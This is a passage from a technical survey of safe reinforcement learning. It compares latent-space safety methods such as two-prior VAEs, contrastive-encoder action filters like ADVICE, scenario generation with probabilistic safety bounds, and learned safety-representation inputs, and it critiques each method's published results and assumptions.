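The distance between the priors also grows with the number of coordinates in which their means differ. If the means differ by 4 in each of 32 latent coordinates, the distance is 4√32, or about 23. A designer who wants a moderate separation can let the priors differ in one coordinate and leave the other 31 to describe the rest of the scene.

**Weight of the KL term.** How much the encoder can reduce the weighted KL term by separating the labels depends on the weight β, the distance d between the means and the share π of unsafe states. If the encoder ignores the label and gives every state the same encoding in this coordinate, the lowest average KL divergence it can reach is ½π(1 − π)d², with a mean part-way between those of the priors. Separating the classes perfectly brings this down to zero. With d = 4, the weighted term then falls by 2β if the classes are equal, by 0.38β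 if 5 per cent of states are unsafe, and by about 0.10β with the 76-to-1 imbalance of the drone data in the previous section. At β = 1, this last reduction is equal to the reconstruction error from getting a single pixel wrong by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Because unsafe states are rare, the term that is supposed to separate them from safe states has a weaker effect. Sampling unsafe states more often during training restores this effect, but the Bayes formula must still use their true base rate. A larger β also helps, until the encoder starts to discard all information except the label.

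The designer can also train a small classifier to predict the label from z and add its error to the loss. The latent model in *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* learns to predict violations in a similar way, but without the two priors. The classifier loss moves states to the correct side of the boundary, and the KL term also gathers them into a compact group. For example, if the classifier uses the Bayes formula with equal base rates, an unsafe state wrongly encoded at z = 1 has a classifier loss of 4.0, and the distance part of its KL term is 4.5. Both strongly favor moving the state towards the unsafe side. At z = −1, the classifier loss is only 0.02, but the distance part of the KL term is still 0.5 and continues to move the state towards −2.

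If labels are plentiful and the designer only needs a yes-or-no decision, there may be no good reason to use a VAE rather than a classifier alone. However, a VAE can also learn from unlabelled images, and its reconstruction error can reveal an unfamiliar input. It can also generate images, so the designer can decode points along the line from 2 to −2 and check whether the agent gets closer to the lava or whether something irrelevant changes, such as the colour of the floor.

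### How training fails

An encoder can reduce the KL term to zero by giving every safe state the encoding N(2, 1) and every unsafe state N(−2, 1). The latent state then contains only a noisy copy of the label. A car 12 m from an obstacle has the same encoding as one 200 m away, so a policy that depends on the latent state cannot use the distance to decide when to brake. This collapse to the prior looks like a perfect result on a scatter plot, which shows two round, well-separated clusters. It can be detected by measuring the average KL divergence of each latent coordinate. If the average is close to zero in every coordinate, the encoder is passing on no detail beyond the label. The collapse is also visible in the reconstructions, because the decoder produces much the same average picture for every safe state.

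Collapse can also happen without separating safe and unsafe states. If unsafe states are rare and β is small, the encoder may ignore the label. With 5 per cent unsafe states and the two distributions' means at ±2, it then maps all states to about 1.8. A histogram of held-out encodings, coloured by label, has a single peak, and the average KL divergence in that coordinate stays near 0.38 instead of falling.

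A network with enough capacity can also memorize which training pictures are unsafe, especially if there are few of them. To detect this, the designer plots the same histogram for episodes not used in training. Whole episodes have to be held out because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and splitting them between training and test would make the test too easy.

Even that test covers only the kinds of danger in the data. Nishida and colleagues examined this limitation with handwritten digits, using three digits as normal data, three as anomalies available for training, and three as anomalies that appeared only in the test. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal example. On the unseen anomalies, a plain VAE trained only on normal digits and scored by reconstruction error reached 89.8 per cent.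 A two-class VAE scored by distance from the normal prior reached 74.8 per cent, and only 60.6 per cent in one of the three arrangements of digits, not far above the 50 per cent of random guessing.

The likely reason is that the two-class model is trained to place known anomalies in one part of the latent space, but nothing in that training makes a new kind land there too. The test was hard because its digits were rotated by 45 degrees, and the training data included rotated examples only of normal digits. The model's priors were also distributions on a sphere, not the Gaussian distributions used here. Adding the reconstruction error to the latent distance raised the score to 87.0 per cent on unseen anomalies and 91.0 per cent on familiar ones. A safety monitor built on a two-prior VAE should probably use both measures, since the latent distance may miss an unfamiliar hazard that the decoder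 reconstructs poorly.

In the remaining failure, the encodings overlap even though the priors are far apart. Bogdoll, Pavlitska and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Latent-Space Clusters for Real-World Anomaly Classification*, trained a two-prior VAE on road images, some of which contained unexpected objects, and classified new images by dividing their latent states into two clusters. With a KL weight of 0.01, the model detected every anomalous image but also flagged 36 per cent of normal ones. With a weight of 0.1, it detected 97 per cent of anomalous images and flagged 32 per cent of normal ones. With weights of 1 and 0.001, it flagged 43 and 41 per cent of normal images.

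If 5 per cent of a car's images contained a hazard and a model flagged 36 per cent of the rest, only about one alarm in eight would be correct. Bogdoll and colleagues conclude that the method is unsuitable for production vehicles and suggest using it to select images for people to review. The detection rate may also overstate the model's ability to detect hazards. The normal training images came from one dataset and the anomalous ones from two others, so the model could have learned to recognize differences between the datasets as well as the objects on the road.

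They also tried a loss that rewarded distance between the two means. This increased the distance significantly, but the latent space was unsuitable for separating normal from anomalous images. The designer chooses the distance between the priors or the loss inflates it, so it doesn't show where individual images are encoded. The distance between the average encodings of held-out safe and unsafe states, divided by twice the standard deviation within each group, is more informative. If the priors are at ±2 but the held-out encodings are centred on ±1 with a standard deviation of 1, this ratio is 1 instead of 2, and the error rate is 16 per cent instead of 2.3 per cent.

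### Does the choice of prior matter once the states are separated?

*When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (Wang, 2026) uses the same ratio to compare standard normal priors with mixture priors. Its experiments were on generative models and did not test safety. Each model worked in the latent space of a VAE and produced several distinct types of output. Wang used reinforcement learning to make the model favour one type, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, and measured robustness by how weak the penalty could be before the other types disappeared.

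On data from a small molecule with three common shapes, the VAE had a separation ratio of 0.81 with a normal prior and 1.03 with a mixture prior. The normal-prior model needed a penalty 71 times as strong as the mixture-prior model did. To separate the effects of the prior and the geometry, Wang then varied each while holding the other fixed. With the geometry matched, switching the prior multiplied the required penalty by 0.995, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.25. The type of prior therefore had no detectable effect of its own on this measure, although the interval does not rule out a difference of about a fifth in either direction.

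The prior still matters, because it largely determines which geometry the training produces. In a test with ten artificial clusters, Wang trained identical encoders under both priors. The normal prior left the ratio at 1.14, while a mixture prior that used the cluster labels raised it to 5.0. The normal prior's KL term penalizes encodings for being tight or far from zero, which separated clusters require. The mixture prior also had one benefit that matching the geometry did not explain. In a simple one-dimensional test where both priors needed the same penalty, it recovered all ten types of output under a strong penalty, while the normal prior recovered only seven.

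The gains in ordinary classification were modest. On the molecule data, accuracy rose from 87.5 to 91.9 per cent, and in one of three training runs the advantage in the required penalty mostly disappeared. A ratio of 1 is also a weak standard for safety. For two groups with equal spread, it equals an Ashman distance of 2, and a threshold half-way between such groups still misclassifies 16 per cent of each. Designers of safe agents should therefore use two priors to get separation, then report the separation achieved on held-out data. Those who get the same separation by another method may lose little by keeping the standard prior.

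### Generating training scenarios between two boundaries

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, discussed earlier as an example of drawing boundaries through a single distribution, tests its method on reinforcement learning agents by giving them extra training on situations that fall between the two boundaries. Prashant and Easwaran (2026) summarize the same work in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*.

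The first phase trains a policy on camera images with PPO for 100,000 episodes. After every episode, it also trains a VAE, with a KL weight of 0.6, to reconstruct the images the agent has just seen. It then runs the trained policy to collect N = 1,000 trajectories and labels each one as safe or unsafe. It labels whole trajectories because some rules, such as a limit on average speed, cannot be checked in a single state.

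Each boundary is a flat surface in the latent space, defined by a linear function B(z) = w·z + b, and the safe region is where B(z) ≥ 0. The inner region, a strict estimate of what is safe, starts from the encoded starting states and grows outwards, adding a state only if the next state is very likely to be inside as well. The outer region, a more generous estimate, starts as nearly the whole latent space and shrinks inwards. States between the two boundaries are "tentatively unsafe".

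Prashant and Easwaran describe two ways to use this gap. The direct way is to pick latent states inside it, decode them and start new episodes there, which requires an expert and a simulator that can be set to any situation. Their algorithm for the second phase avoids these requirements. It takes latent states in the gap, adds neighbours within a distance of 0.05, decodes them all, and searches for recorded trajectories that passed through such states. The agent then trains for another 100,000 episodes from the starting states of those trajectories.

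The guarantee comes from scenario optimization, a branch of statistics that bounds how often a rule fitted to N random examples will fail on new ones. Let |φ| be the number of adjustable parameters in the boundary and k the number of trajectories that break the constraint. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance of a violation in a new trajectory is at most ε, provided that

C(k + |φ| − 1, k) · Σᵢ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ,  with i running from 0 to k + |φ| − 1

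where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In the experiments δ = 0.001, so the intended confidence is 99.9 per cent. Applying the calculation to each boundary gives a lower bound ε₁ and an upper bound ε₂ on the probability of a violation.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions: every starting state is safe, the stricter region lies inside the more lenient one, and the trajectories collected in training are representative of those the same policy will produce in use. The third is the hardest to meet, since it will not hold when a robot meets new surroundings. Prashant and Easwaran call this third assumption trivial, though they also name differences between training and deployment as a reason policies fail.

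There is also a problem with the arithmetic. To compute the bounds, they use a shorter formula:

ε ≥ (1/N) [ k + |φ| − 1 + √( 2(k + |φ| − 1) ln(1/δ) ) ]

The short formula gives smaller values of ε than the theorem requires. In the simplest case, the latent state is one number (|φ| = 2) and there are no violations in 1,000 trajectories. The short formula then gives ε = 0.0047, but the theorem requires about 0.0092. With ε = 0.0047, the theorem gives a confidence of only about 95 per cent. The gap widens with more parameters and more violations because the short formula leaves out the factor C(k + |φ| − 1, k). The published bounds are therefore more useful for comparing methods than as guarantees at the stated confidence.

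Prashant and Easwaran tested the method on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The table gives the lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation and the average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. All rows except the top one show results after the second phase.

| Second phase of training | Ant: bounds | Ant: reward | CartPole: bounds | CartPole: reward |
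|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.21 to 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Scenarios from the gap | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.96 |
| More PPO | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.21 to 0.43 | 0.91 |
| PPO with disturbed transitions | 0.12 to 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.12 to 0.51 | 0.62 |
| CoDE (generated environments) | 0.08 to 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.15 to 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Genetic curriculum | 0.14 to 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.06 to 0.24 | 0.93 |
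| Curriculum adversarial training | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.95 |

Training on scenarios from the gap gave the lowest upper bound in both environments and reduced reward little or not at all. Further PPO training for the same number of episodes barely changed the upper bound, so the choice of starting states seems to account for most of the improvement. The advantage over curriculum adversarial training, which deliberately disturbs the agent, is smaller. The figures are averages over several random seeds with no measure of spread, so it is hard to judge the difference between 0.15 and 0.19 in CartPole. Even the lowest upper bounds allow a violation in roughly one trajectory out of six.

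Prashant and Easwaran say the VAE was necessary because it places states with similar observable features close together, so the neighbours of a doubtful state are likely to be doubtful too. This is less reliable when states that look similar have very different risks, such as when the car is 9.9 m and 10.1 m from the obstacle.

A flat boundary is also a strong restriction for a VAE trained without safety labels. The two-prior model would suit this method better. When both priors have the same variance, the log-odds of being unsafe are a linear function of z, as in the one-dimensional example, so the best boundary between them is exactly flat. Combining the method with the two-prior model would only require changing the KL term and labeling individual states as safe or unsafe, and it would test the two-prior model in reinforcement learning for the first time.

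## Contrastive autoencoders that block unsafe actions during learning

A two-prior VAE requires the designer to decide where in the latent space safe and unsafe states should go. With a contrastive loss, the designer decides only how far apart they should be. Training takes two labelled examples at a time, encodes them as z₁ and z₂, and computes

L = ‖z₁ − z₂‖²  if the labels match

L = max(0, m − ‖z₁ − z₂‖²)  if the labels differ

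where m is called the margin. Suppose m = 10. Two safe states at a squared distance of 4 cost 4, and training lowers the cost by pulling them together. A safe and an unsafe state at the same squared distance cost 6, and training pushes them apart. At a squared distance of 12 they cost nothing, so the loss leaves them where they are.

*Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping* (Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun, 2006) uses an early form of this loss to learn a function that can also map new inputs, which a safety check has to do constantly. For examples that belong apart, its loss is proportional to (m − distance)², so it pushes hardest when the two encodings coincide. The version above pushes in proportion to the distance, with a force of 6 at a distance of 3 but only 0.2 at a distance of 0.1. The examples that the encoder confuses most therefore get the weakest correction.

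The loss depends only on distances between latent states, so shifting every state by the same amount does not change it. It doesn't prescribe a centre or spread for either group, and it provides no densities for Bayes' rule. If a new state lies at a distance of 2 from the known unsafe states, the loss alone can't convert that distance into a probability. A designer who needs a probability has to estimate it separately or use a classifier that outputs a risk, such as Zhang and Guo's.

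As with two priors, the encoder can minimize the loss by keeping only the label, so designers usually add a decoder and a reconstruction error to preserve other details of the scene.

### A distance check in the lava grid

Doan and colleagues built their method on an earlier one from *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues, 2019). The earlier method uses several solved tasks in the same environment, such as reaching different goals in one building. It identifies actions that were much worse than the best available action in all of these tasks, and uses them to learn a value for every action in every state. When the agent later explores a new task, the method usually rejects any action whose value is below the average for that state and makes the agent pick another.

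This works well beside lava. If turning left and turning right each have a value of 0 and moving forward has a value of −0.9, the average is −0.3 and the method blocks only the forward move. On open floor, the values might be 0, 0 and −0.01, with the −0.01 due to estimation error. The average is then about −0.003, so the method still blocks the forward move, which can keep the agent from reaching its goal.

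Doan and colleagues apply the earlier method's check only where the latent space indicates danger. An autoencoder turns the picture of the grid into a latent state, and a contrastive loss separates safe states from undesirable ones, where the next action could cause a violation. The program stores the encodings of undesirable states in a buffer and, at each step, computes their average distance from the current latent state. If the average is below 2.5, the agent's proposed action must pass the check. Otherwise the agent acts freely, so small errors on open floor no longer matter.

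They compared five agents on three lava tasks from MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds, training each for 200,000 steps with three random seeds. Their agent solved tasks on which the earlier method earned no reward, but it also committed more violations. The higher violation count is hard to interpret alone, because an agent that stays on safe floor commits few violations and does nothing useful. Three seeds are too few to measure either difference well.

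*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that helps to explain the zero reward. An agent that trains and runs with a perfect filter, which replaces an action only if it could take the agent out of the feasible set, can eventually earn as much as the best policy that never commits a violation. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that also blocks harmless actions, since the best safe policy may need one of them, as it needs the forward move in the grid. The latent distance check makes the filter more permissive, which should raise the achievable reward, but it also lets through dangerous actions in any undesirable state that the encoder misplaces.

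A learned encoder is unnecessary when the lava's position and rules are known. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) compute the risk of each action in MiniGrid from an explicit model of the grid, and block actions above a chosen risk before the agent has made any mistakes. The grid experiments with a learned encoder are useful as a test of what an agent can do with images alone.

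### Where to put the threshold

Doan and colleagues set the threshold of 2.5 by hand, but the distances it applies to depend on the margin. The margin is a squared distance, so the example's margin of 10 pushes safe and undesirable states about 3.16 apart. Suppose all the undesirable states share one encoding and a safe state lies exactly at the margin. If 2.5 is an ordinary distance, the threshold is cautious, because a disturbance of 0.66 is enough to make the safe state look dangerous, while an undesirable state has to move by 2.5 to look safe. If 2.5 is a squared distance, the threshold is at 1.58, halfway between the two. In both cases, 2.5 suits only one margin, since raising the margin to 40 would double the distance between the groups without changing the threshold.

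Averaging over the buffer can also make the agent miss danger when the undesirable states form separate groups. Suppose training leaves them in two equal groups 6 apart, perhaps because lava on the left of the image looks different from lava on the right. A new undesirable state in the middle of one group is about 0 from half the buffer and 6 from the other half, so its average distance is 3. This is above the threshold, so the agent skips the check even though the state closely resembles hundreds of known dangers. Using the distance to the nearest few examples would avoid this problem.

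*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) sets its threshold from data. Its filter runs on a world model, and the user supplies a picture of what to avoid. The filter compares the current latent state with that of the picture by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In a simulated driving task, the filter judged 48 per cent of unsafe states to be safe when it used the world model's own latent states. (The paper reports this figure as a false-positive rate, and the precision and recall beside it imply that "positive" means safe.) Agrawal and colleagues then trained a small extra network so that similarity fell steadily as the distance between two car positions grew, which reduced the error to 8.2 per cent.

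Distance in the latent space of a world model trained to predict images was thus a poor guide to danger, much as pixel differences are in the lava grid. The fix required the car's true positions as labels for training the extra network. A contrastive loss needs only safe or unsafe labels, but it can't teach the encoder a gradual scale of danger.

Agrawal and colleagues chose the threshold by conformal calibration. They collected held-out pairs of images that should count as similar because the car's positions were less than half a metre apart, and ranked the pairs by similarity. With 999 such pairs and a permitted miss rate of 10 per cent, the threshold is the similarity of the 900th most similar pair. A new pair of the same kind then falls below the threshold at most one time in ten. The designer can repeat this with little effort whenever the encoder changes, and the same procedure could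 replace the fixed value of 2.5. The guarantee covers only the comparison between two images. The filter's decision also depends on a learned hazard value, whose error Agrawal and colleagues assume is small.

### ADVICE: a vote among stored examples

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) introduces ADVICE, a filter for agents with continuous controls, such as some robots, rather than a grid agent's three actions. ADVICE encodes the state together with the proposed action, so the latent space can be used to judge the action directly. The designer does not supply a model of the environment or a list of dangers.

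In the experiments, a simulated two-wheeled car takes 16 distance readings for each type of object. The two types, goal and obstacles, give 32 readings, and two control values bring the encoder's input to 34 numbers. The encoder compresses these into a latent state of two numbers.

The car first drives for 1,000 episodes without protection. ADVICE labels a state-action pair unsafe if the next state is a violation, such as a collision. It labels a pair safe if it is the first in an episode or if the next state is the goal. It discards the rest as inconclusive. A drive that crashes after 400 steps without reaching the goal contributes two examples, its first step and its last.

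Comparing every example with every other gives the encoder more to train on from this small set, though it adds no new kinds of crash. If 300 of the 1,000 episodes ended in a crash and none reached the goal, there would be 1,300 examples but 844,350 comparisons, 300,000 of them between a safe and an unsafe example. The encoder trains on these comparisons with a contrastive loss and a reconstruction error.

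The unsafe label marks only the last action before a collision, which is too late to help a fast car. Training leaves out the steps leading up to that action, so a warning several steps earlier is possible only if the encoder happens to place them near the crashes in latent space.

After training, ADVICE stores the encoded examples and checks each action in four steps:

1. It encodes the current state and the proposed action, and finds the five nearest stored examples.
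2. If at least K of the five are safe, the car carries out the action. K is 4 by default.
3. Otherwise, ADVICE divides each control into a set of levels, forms every combination, and puts each combination through the same vote.
4. Among those that pass, the car carries out the one with the highest expected reward, as estimated by the agent's own value function.

If each of the car's two controls had ten levels, the search would have to check 100 combinations. A robot arm with seven joints would have ten million, so the search would need a different design.

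If no combination passes, ADVICE lets the original action go ahead. Bethell and colleagues reason that when every option looks unsafe, the one with the highest expected reward is the best choice. This seems a poor rule for the most dangerous moments. The original action might have no safe neighbours out of five while an alternative has three, and the alternative is surely the better choice. Pranger and Könighofer handle the same situation by allowing only the least risky actions, and ADVICE could similarly choose the action with the most safe neighbours.

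### How the caution adapts

ADVICE adjusts K after every episode by comparing recent violations with older ones. Let μᵣ be the share of the last 3 episodes that ended in a violation, and μ_d the share of the last 25. The spread is σ_d = √( μ_d (1 − μ_d) ). K rises by 1, up to a maximum of 5, if μᵣ > μ_d + σ_d. It falls by 1, down to a minimum of 3, if μᵣ < μ_d − σ_d.

Suppose the car crashes once after 24 clean episodes. Then μᵣ is 0.33, μ_d is 0.04 and σ_d is about 0.20. The recent share exceeds the limit of 0.24, so K rises, and it rises again after the next episode because the crash is still among the last three. If there had been one earlier crash among the 25 episodes, the limit would be 0.35 and K would stay the same. The rule therefore raises K after unusual crashes but not when the agent crashes regularly.

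The condition for lowering K looks wrong as printed. Unless more than half of the last 25 episodes ended in a violation, μ_d − σ_d is zero or negative, and μᵣ can't be below it. A car that had stopped crashing would therefore stay restricted. The published example suggests that the program also lowers K when the two sides are equal. In a run with a 10-episode window instead of 25, a crash at episode 1,553 raised K, and K fell again at episode 1,564, when the crash had dropped out of the window and both sides were zero. In practice, K appears to fall after a full window without violations.

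The choice of windows made little difference. Bethell and colleagues tried six combinations on a task with randomly placed obstacles, and the average number of violations ranged from 50 to 58 in 1,000 episodes, with standard deviations of 5 to 10. About one episode in twenty therefore still ended in a violation with the filter on. Changing the fixed value of K had a clearer effect, as higher values led to fewer violations and slightly less reward.

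### Results and costs

The tests used five car navigation tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning. In the semi-random goal task, six fixed obstacles form a wall with a gap just wide enough for the car. The randomised goal task moves the obstacles in every episode. In the circle task, the car earns reward for driving fast around a circle with obstacles in the way, and in the button task, it has to press the right one of four buttons. The fifth task replaces the obstacles with zones that add a cost for each step the car spends in them.

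All the agents used DDPG, a common learning algorithm for continuous actions. One had no protection, and two others learned with an adjustable penalty on violations (DDPG-Lag and RCPO). Another used a conservative safety critic, a network trained to err on the side of overestimating danger. The last used a table of past mistakes, based on an earlier idea. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, 2022) proposed that agents record each catastrophic action and never repeat it in the same state.

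Over five runs per task, Bethell and colleagues report about 50 per cent fewer violations with ADVICE than with the competing methods. DDPG-Lag came closest to ADVICE. The safety critic and RCPO reduced violations only slightly. Bethell and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the cost signal, which the agents received only at a violation.

The table of mistakes blocked no actions in any task, so the agent using it was in effect a second unprotected agent. A stored mistake counted as a match only if all 32 readings and the action were the same after rounding, and 32 readings rounded to one decimal place have about 2 × 10³³ possible combinations. This failure is good evidence that some kind of compression is necessary, but it doesn't show that the compression has to be contrastive. The comparison doesn't include the test that would settle this, which is to use the same vote on the latent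 states of an ordinary autoencoder.

The evidence is less clear on the task with cost zones. The main text reports that ADVICE had the lowest average cost, but the appendix describes its cost as one of the lowest and similar to that of the methods that use costs.

ADVICE earned less reward than the other methods in the standard tests. In the semi-random goal task, it drove around the wall while the unprotected agent went through the gap. The reward at each step depends on getting closer to the goal, so the detour loses points at first and leaves less time to arrive. When Bethell and colleagues doubled the time limit in the randomised goal task, ADVICE's reward came close to that of the other methods.

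Computation was the larger cost. The table shows the hours of training for one run, on a cluster with two Nvidia H100 processors.

| Task | ADVICE | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-random goal | 12 | 3 |
| Randomised goal | 24 | 4 |
| Randomised button | 24 | 5 |
| Randomised circle | 12 | 3 |
| Goal with cost zones | 12 | 5 |

For comparison, Oh and colleagues recorded no violations during training with the same type of car on a goal task and a circle task. Their filter simulated the consequences of each action before allowing it and had a learned fallback policy that could stop the car. Their tasks were easier because the obstacles stayed in fixed places, but most of the difference probably comes from their use of a simulator, which ADVICE is meant to work without.

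### Violations before the encoder exists

The halving of violations applies to episodes 1,000 to 2,000. The main results set every agent's count to zero at episode 1,000, so they leave out the crashes that ADVICE needs for its training data. If an unprotected agent crashed at a constant rate, halving that rate from episode 1,000 onwards would reduce total crashes by 25 per cent over 2,000 episodes and by 45 per cent over 10,000. The early crashes do no harm in a simulator, but a designer who has a simulator could also use it to check actions. A thousand unprotected episodes may be unacceptable on a real robot.

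Bethell and colleagues acknowledged this cold start and tested activating the filter earlier. With fewer episodes to learn from, the filter prevented fewer violations and the car reached fewer goals. They consider 500 to 1,000 episodes workable, compared with roughly 10,000 for an earlier method that learns a model of the environment.

Their better solution is to reuse the filter, which they trained on the randomised goal task and transferred to the semi-random one. There it cut violations by more than half over 1,000 episodes without a new unprotected phase. This supports training the filter in one setting and using it to protect the agent in another. However, both tasks used the same robot, sensors and type of obstacle, and the training task was the more varied of the two. Transfer from a simulator to a real car would be much harder.

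### One cluster for every kind of danger

A contrastive loss with two labels pulls all unsafe examples towards one point, even if they have little in common. In the button task, these include hitting an obstacle and pressing the wrong button. To satisfy the loss, the encoder has to discard the differences between them, but keeping those differences lowers the reconstruction error. With only two numbers in the latent state, the encoder can do little to balance the two objectives. Safe examples can be just as varied. The first step of an episode and the last step before the goal may have nothing in common except the label.

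Bethell and colleagues note that safe and unsafe examples overlap considerably in the button task, but they don't try a loss that allows several clusters. The vote makes this problem less serious because it depends only on the five nearest examples, so two separate groups of crashes can both work as warnings. The average distance in Doan and colleagues' method needs a single compact group. A simple improvement would be to pull an unsafe example only towards unsafe examples of the same kind, or only towards its nearest unsafe neighbours, and still push it away from all safe ones.

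### A policy that outgrows its training data

The encoder learns from the first 1,000 episodes, when the car drives badly. As the policy improves, the car goes faster and reaches places it rarely visited before. The published algorithm trains the encoder once and then changes only K. Raising K makes the filter require more safe neighbours, which helps if a new situation lands between the safe and unsafe groups. But if the encoder places a new danger deep among the safe examples, all five neighbours are safe and no value of K will block the action.

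Bethell and colleagues prove that the chance of misjudging a new example is at most exp(−γ² / 2σ²), where γ is the smallest distance between a safe and an unsafe encoding and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the latent space. For γ = 3σ, the bound is about 1.1 per cent. The proof assumes that, apart from noise, a new example lies as far from the opposite group as the training examples do. An encoder that has memorized its training data can have a large γ and still misplace new situations, so the bound does not rule out such errors.

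Updating the filter during training is the obvious remedy, but it has drawbacks. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its filter without a latent space, by repeatedly estimating from the agent's experience how likely each action is to lead to each state. In three of its test environments, performance dropped temporarily after an update. The estimates were also less conservative for high-reward states, because the agent visited them often and this reduced the uncertainty. In an aircraft task, this led the agent to take slightly more risk than one whose filter used the true probabilities.

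A retrained contrastive encoder would also have trouble correcting its false alarms, because the agent never finds out what an action blocked by the filter would have done. Keeping the early crashes in memory would make up for the shortage of new ones, but correcting the false alarms would require letting some doubtful actions through.

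## Feeding a learned safety estimate into policy training

Designers can give the policy the safety estimate, as an extra input or as part of its reward, instead of using the estimate to block doubtful actions. Because nothing is blocked, the agent still has accidents while it learns, but it can also discover that an action estimated to be unsafe is actually safe.

### Steps to danger as an extra input

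*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem of agents that are too cautious. In one grid world, the agent has to cross an island without stepping into the water. A standard agent fell in early, came to expect low reward everywhere, and ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start. When the researchers also gave the agent its distance to the nearest water, it learned which cells were risky and reached the goal.

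An agent doesn't usually get that distance, so Mani and colleagues train a second network to provide something similar. For each state, the network outputs a vector of probabilities that the agent will first reach an unsafe state in exactly 1, 2, ..., H steps. The last entry also includes the probability that no violation occurs within H steps. The policy receives this vector along with the state, or with the latent state if the agent has a camera.

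After each episode, the program labels every state with the number of steps that remained until a violation, or H if there was none. The loss for a state is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the label. To keep the vector short, the program groups the steps into bins of four, so a horizon of 80 steps takes 20 numbers.

Suppose H = 5 and the network produces these vectors for two states in the lava grid:

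| State | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

In both state A and state B, the chance of a violation within four steps is 0.30, so that number alone cannot distinguish them. But any violation would come at the next step in A and at the fourth step in B, so an agent in A may have to turn now, while an agent in B has three more steps. Discounting separates A from B but can give the same value to states with different risks. With γ = 0.9, the discounted risk is 0.27 in A and 0.20 in B, but it is also 0.27 in a state with a 0.41 chance of a violation at the fourth step.

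The vector only accounts for violations within the next H steps. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long single track that leads to an unsafe state. An agent at the start of the track can no longer avoid the violation, but the network rates its state as safe because the violation is beyond the horizon. Like Zhang and Guo's risk estimate, the vector can also be too pessimistic, because it describes what earlier policies did rather than what the best policy could do.

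### Why the network learns from old experience

Mani and colleagues give two reasons for training the safety estimate on data from earlier policies, even though the current policy is the one that uses it. Earlier policies visited more of the environment than the current one does. An estimate tied to the current policy would also change at every update, so the policy would be learning from an input whose meaning kept changing.

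The paper describes the network as learning from the agent's entire experience, but its code keeps a fixed-size buffer and discards the oldest episodes. Very old data would come from policies too different from the current one to be useful.

Giving the policy a single number, the current policy's expected chance of a violation, did not help. The learning algorithm tested already estimates future cost, so the number probably added nothing new. A full vector trained only on the current policy's episodes did help, and one trained on past experience helped more. Both using a vector and the choice of training data therefore seem to matter.

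### Results in simulation and on recorded traffic

The main tests covered four tasks. In the first, a robot hand with 24 joints must turn a pen without dropping it, and in the second, a car must drive through traffic. The other two use Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium, where a simple robot must reach a goal in one task and press the right button in the other. Mani and colleagues added the vector to four existing algorithms and trained each version with five random seeds. The table shows two of these algorithms. CPO limits each policy update to keep the expected cost within bounds, and CRPO alternates between raising reward and lowering cost.

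| Task and measure | CPO | CPO with vector | CRPO | CRPO with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen: return | 4,154 | 7,176 | 7,893 | 8,800 |
| Pen: drops during training | 6,667 | 4,797 | 5,752 | 4,626 |
| Driving: success rate | 9% | 47% | 22% | 53% |
| Driving: total cost in training | 2,715 | 1,997 | 2,966 | 2,889 |
| Goal: return | 6.3 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Goal: cost per 100 steps | 1.61 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.51 |
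| Button: return | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Button: cost per 100 steps | 1.64 | 1.53 | 1.58 | 1.53 |

In all 16 combinations of task and algorithm, the vector improved average performance and reduced average violations. Some of the differences, such as the driving cost with CRPO, are small compared with the spread between seeds. Performance usually improved more than safety did, which fits the original diagnosis of too much caution.

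One of the other algorithms, SauteRL, also adds safety information, the remaining cost budget, to the policy's input. It did poorly on the pen and driving tasks. Mani and colleagues suspect that the budget provides too little information there, because it doesn't change until a violation has occurred.

Reward improved most with camera images. On the goal task, CPO's return rose from 2.5 to 8.1, and its cost per 100 steps fell from 2.0 to 1.7. The paper reports this as a 30 per cent reduction in cost, but the total cost rate fell by only 15 per cent. The 30 per cent figure matches the reduction in the part of the rate above 1.0, which is probably the rate that the cost limit allows.

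The network also transferred between tasks. After it was trained on the button task and frozen, a new agent using it learned the goal task faster than an agent trained with plain CPO, though a network trained from scratch on the goal task gave better final performance. Fine-tuning the transferred network closed that gap.

A later test had more mixed results. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, added the vector to five algorithms and trained them in a simulator that replays recorded traffic. On scenarios from the Waymo dataset, the average cost assigned to collisions and leaving the road fell for four of the five. On scenarios from NuPlan, it fell for three but rose from 2.49 to 5.17 for one and from 1.56 to 3.52 for the other.

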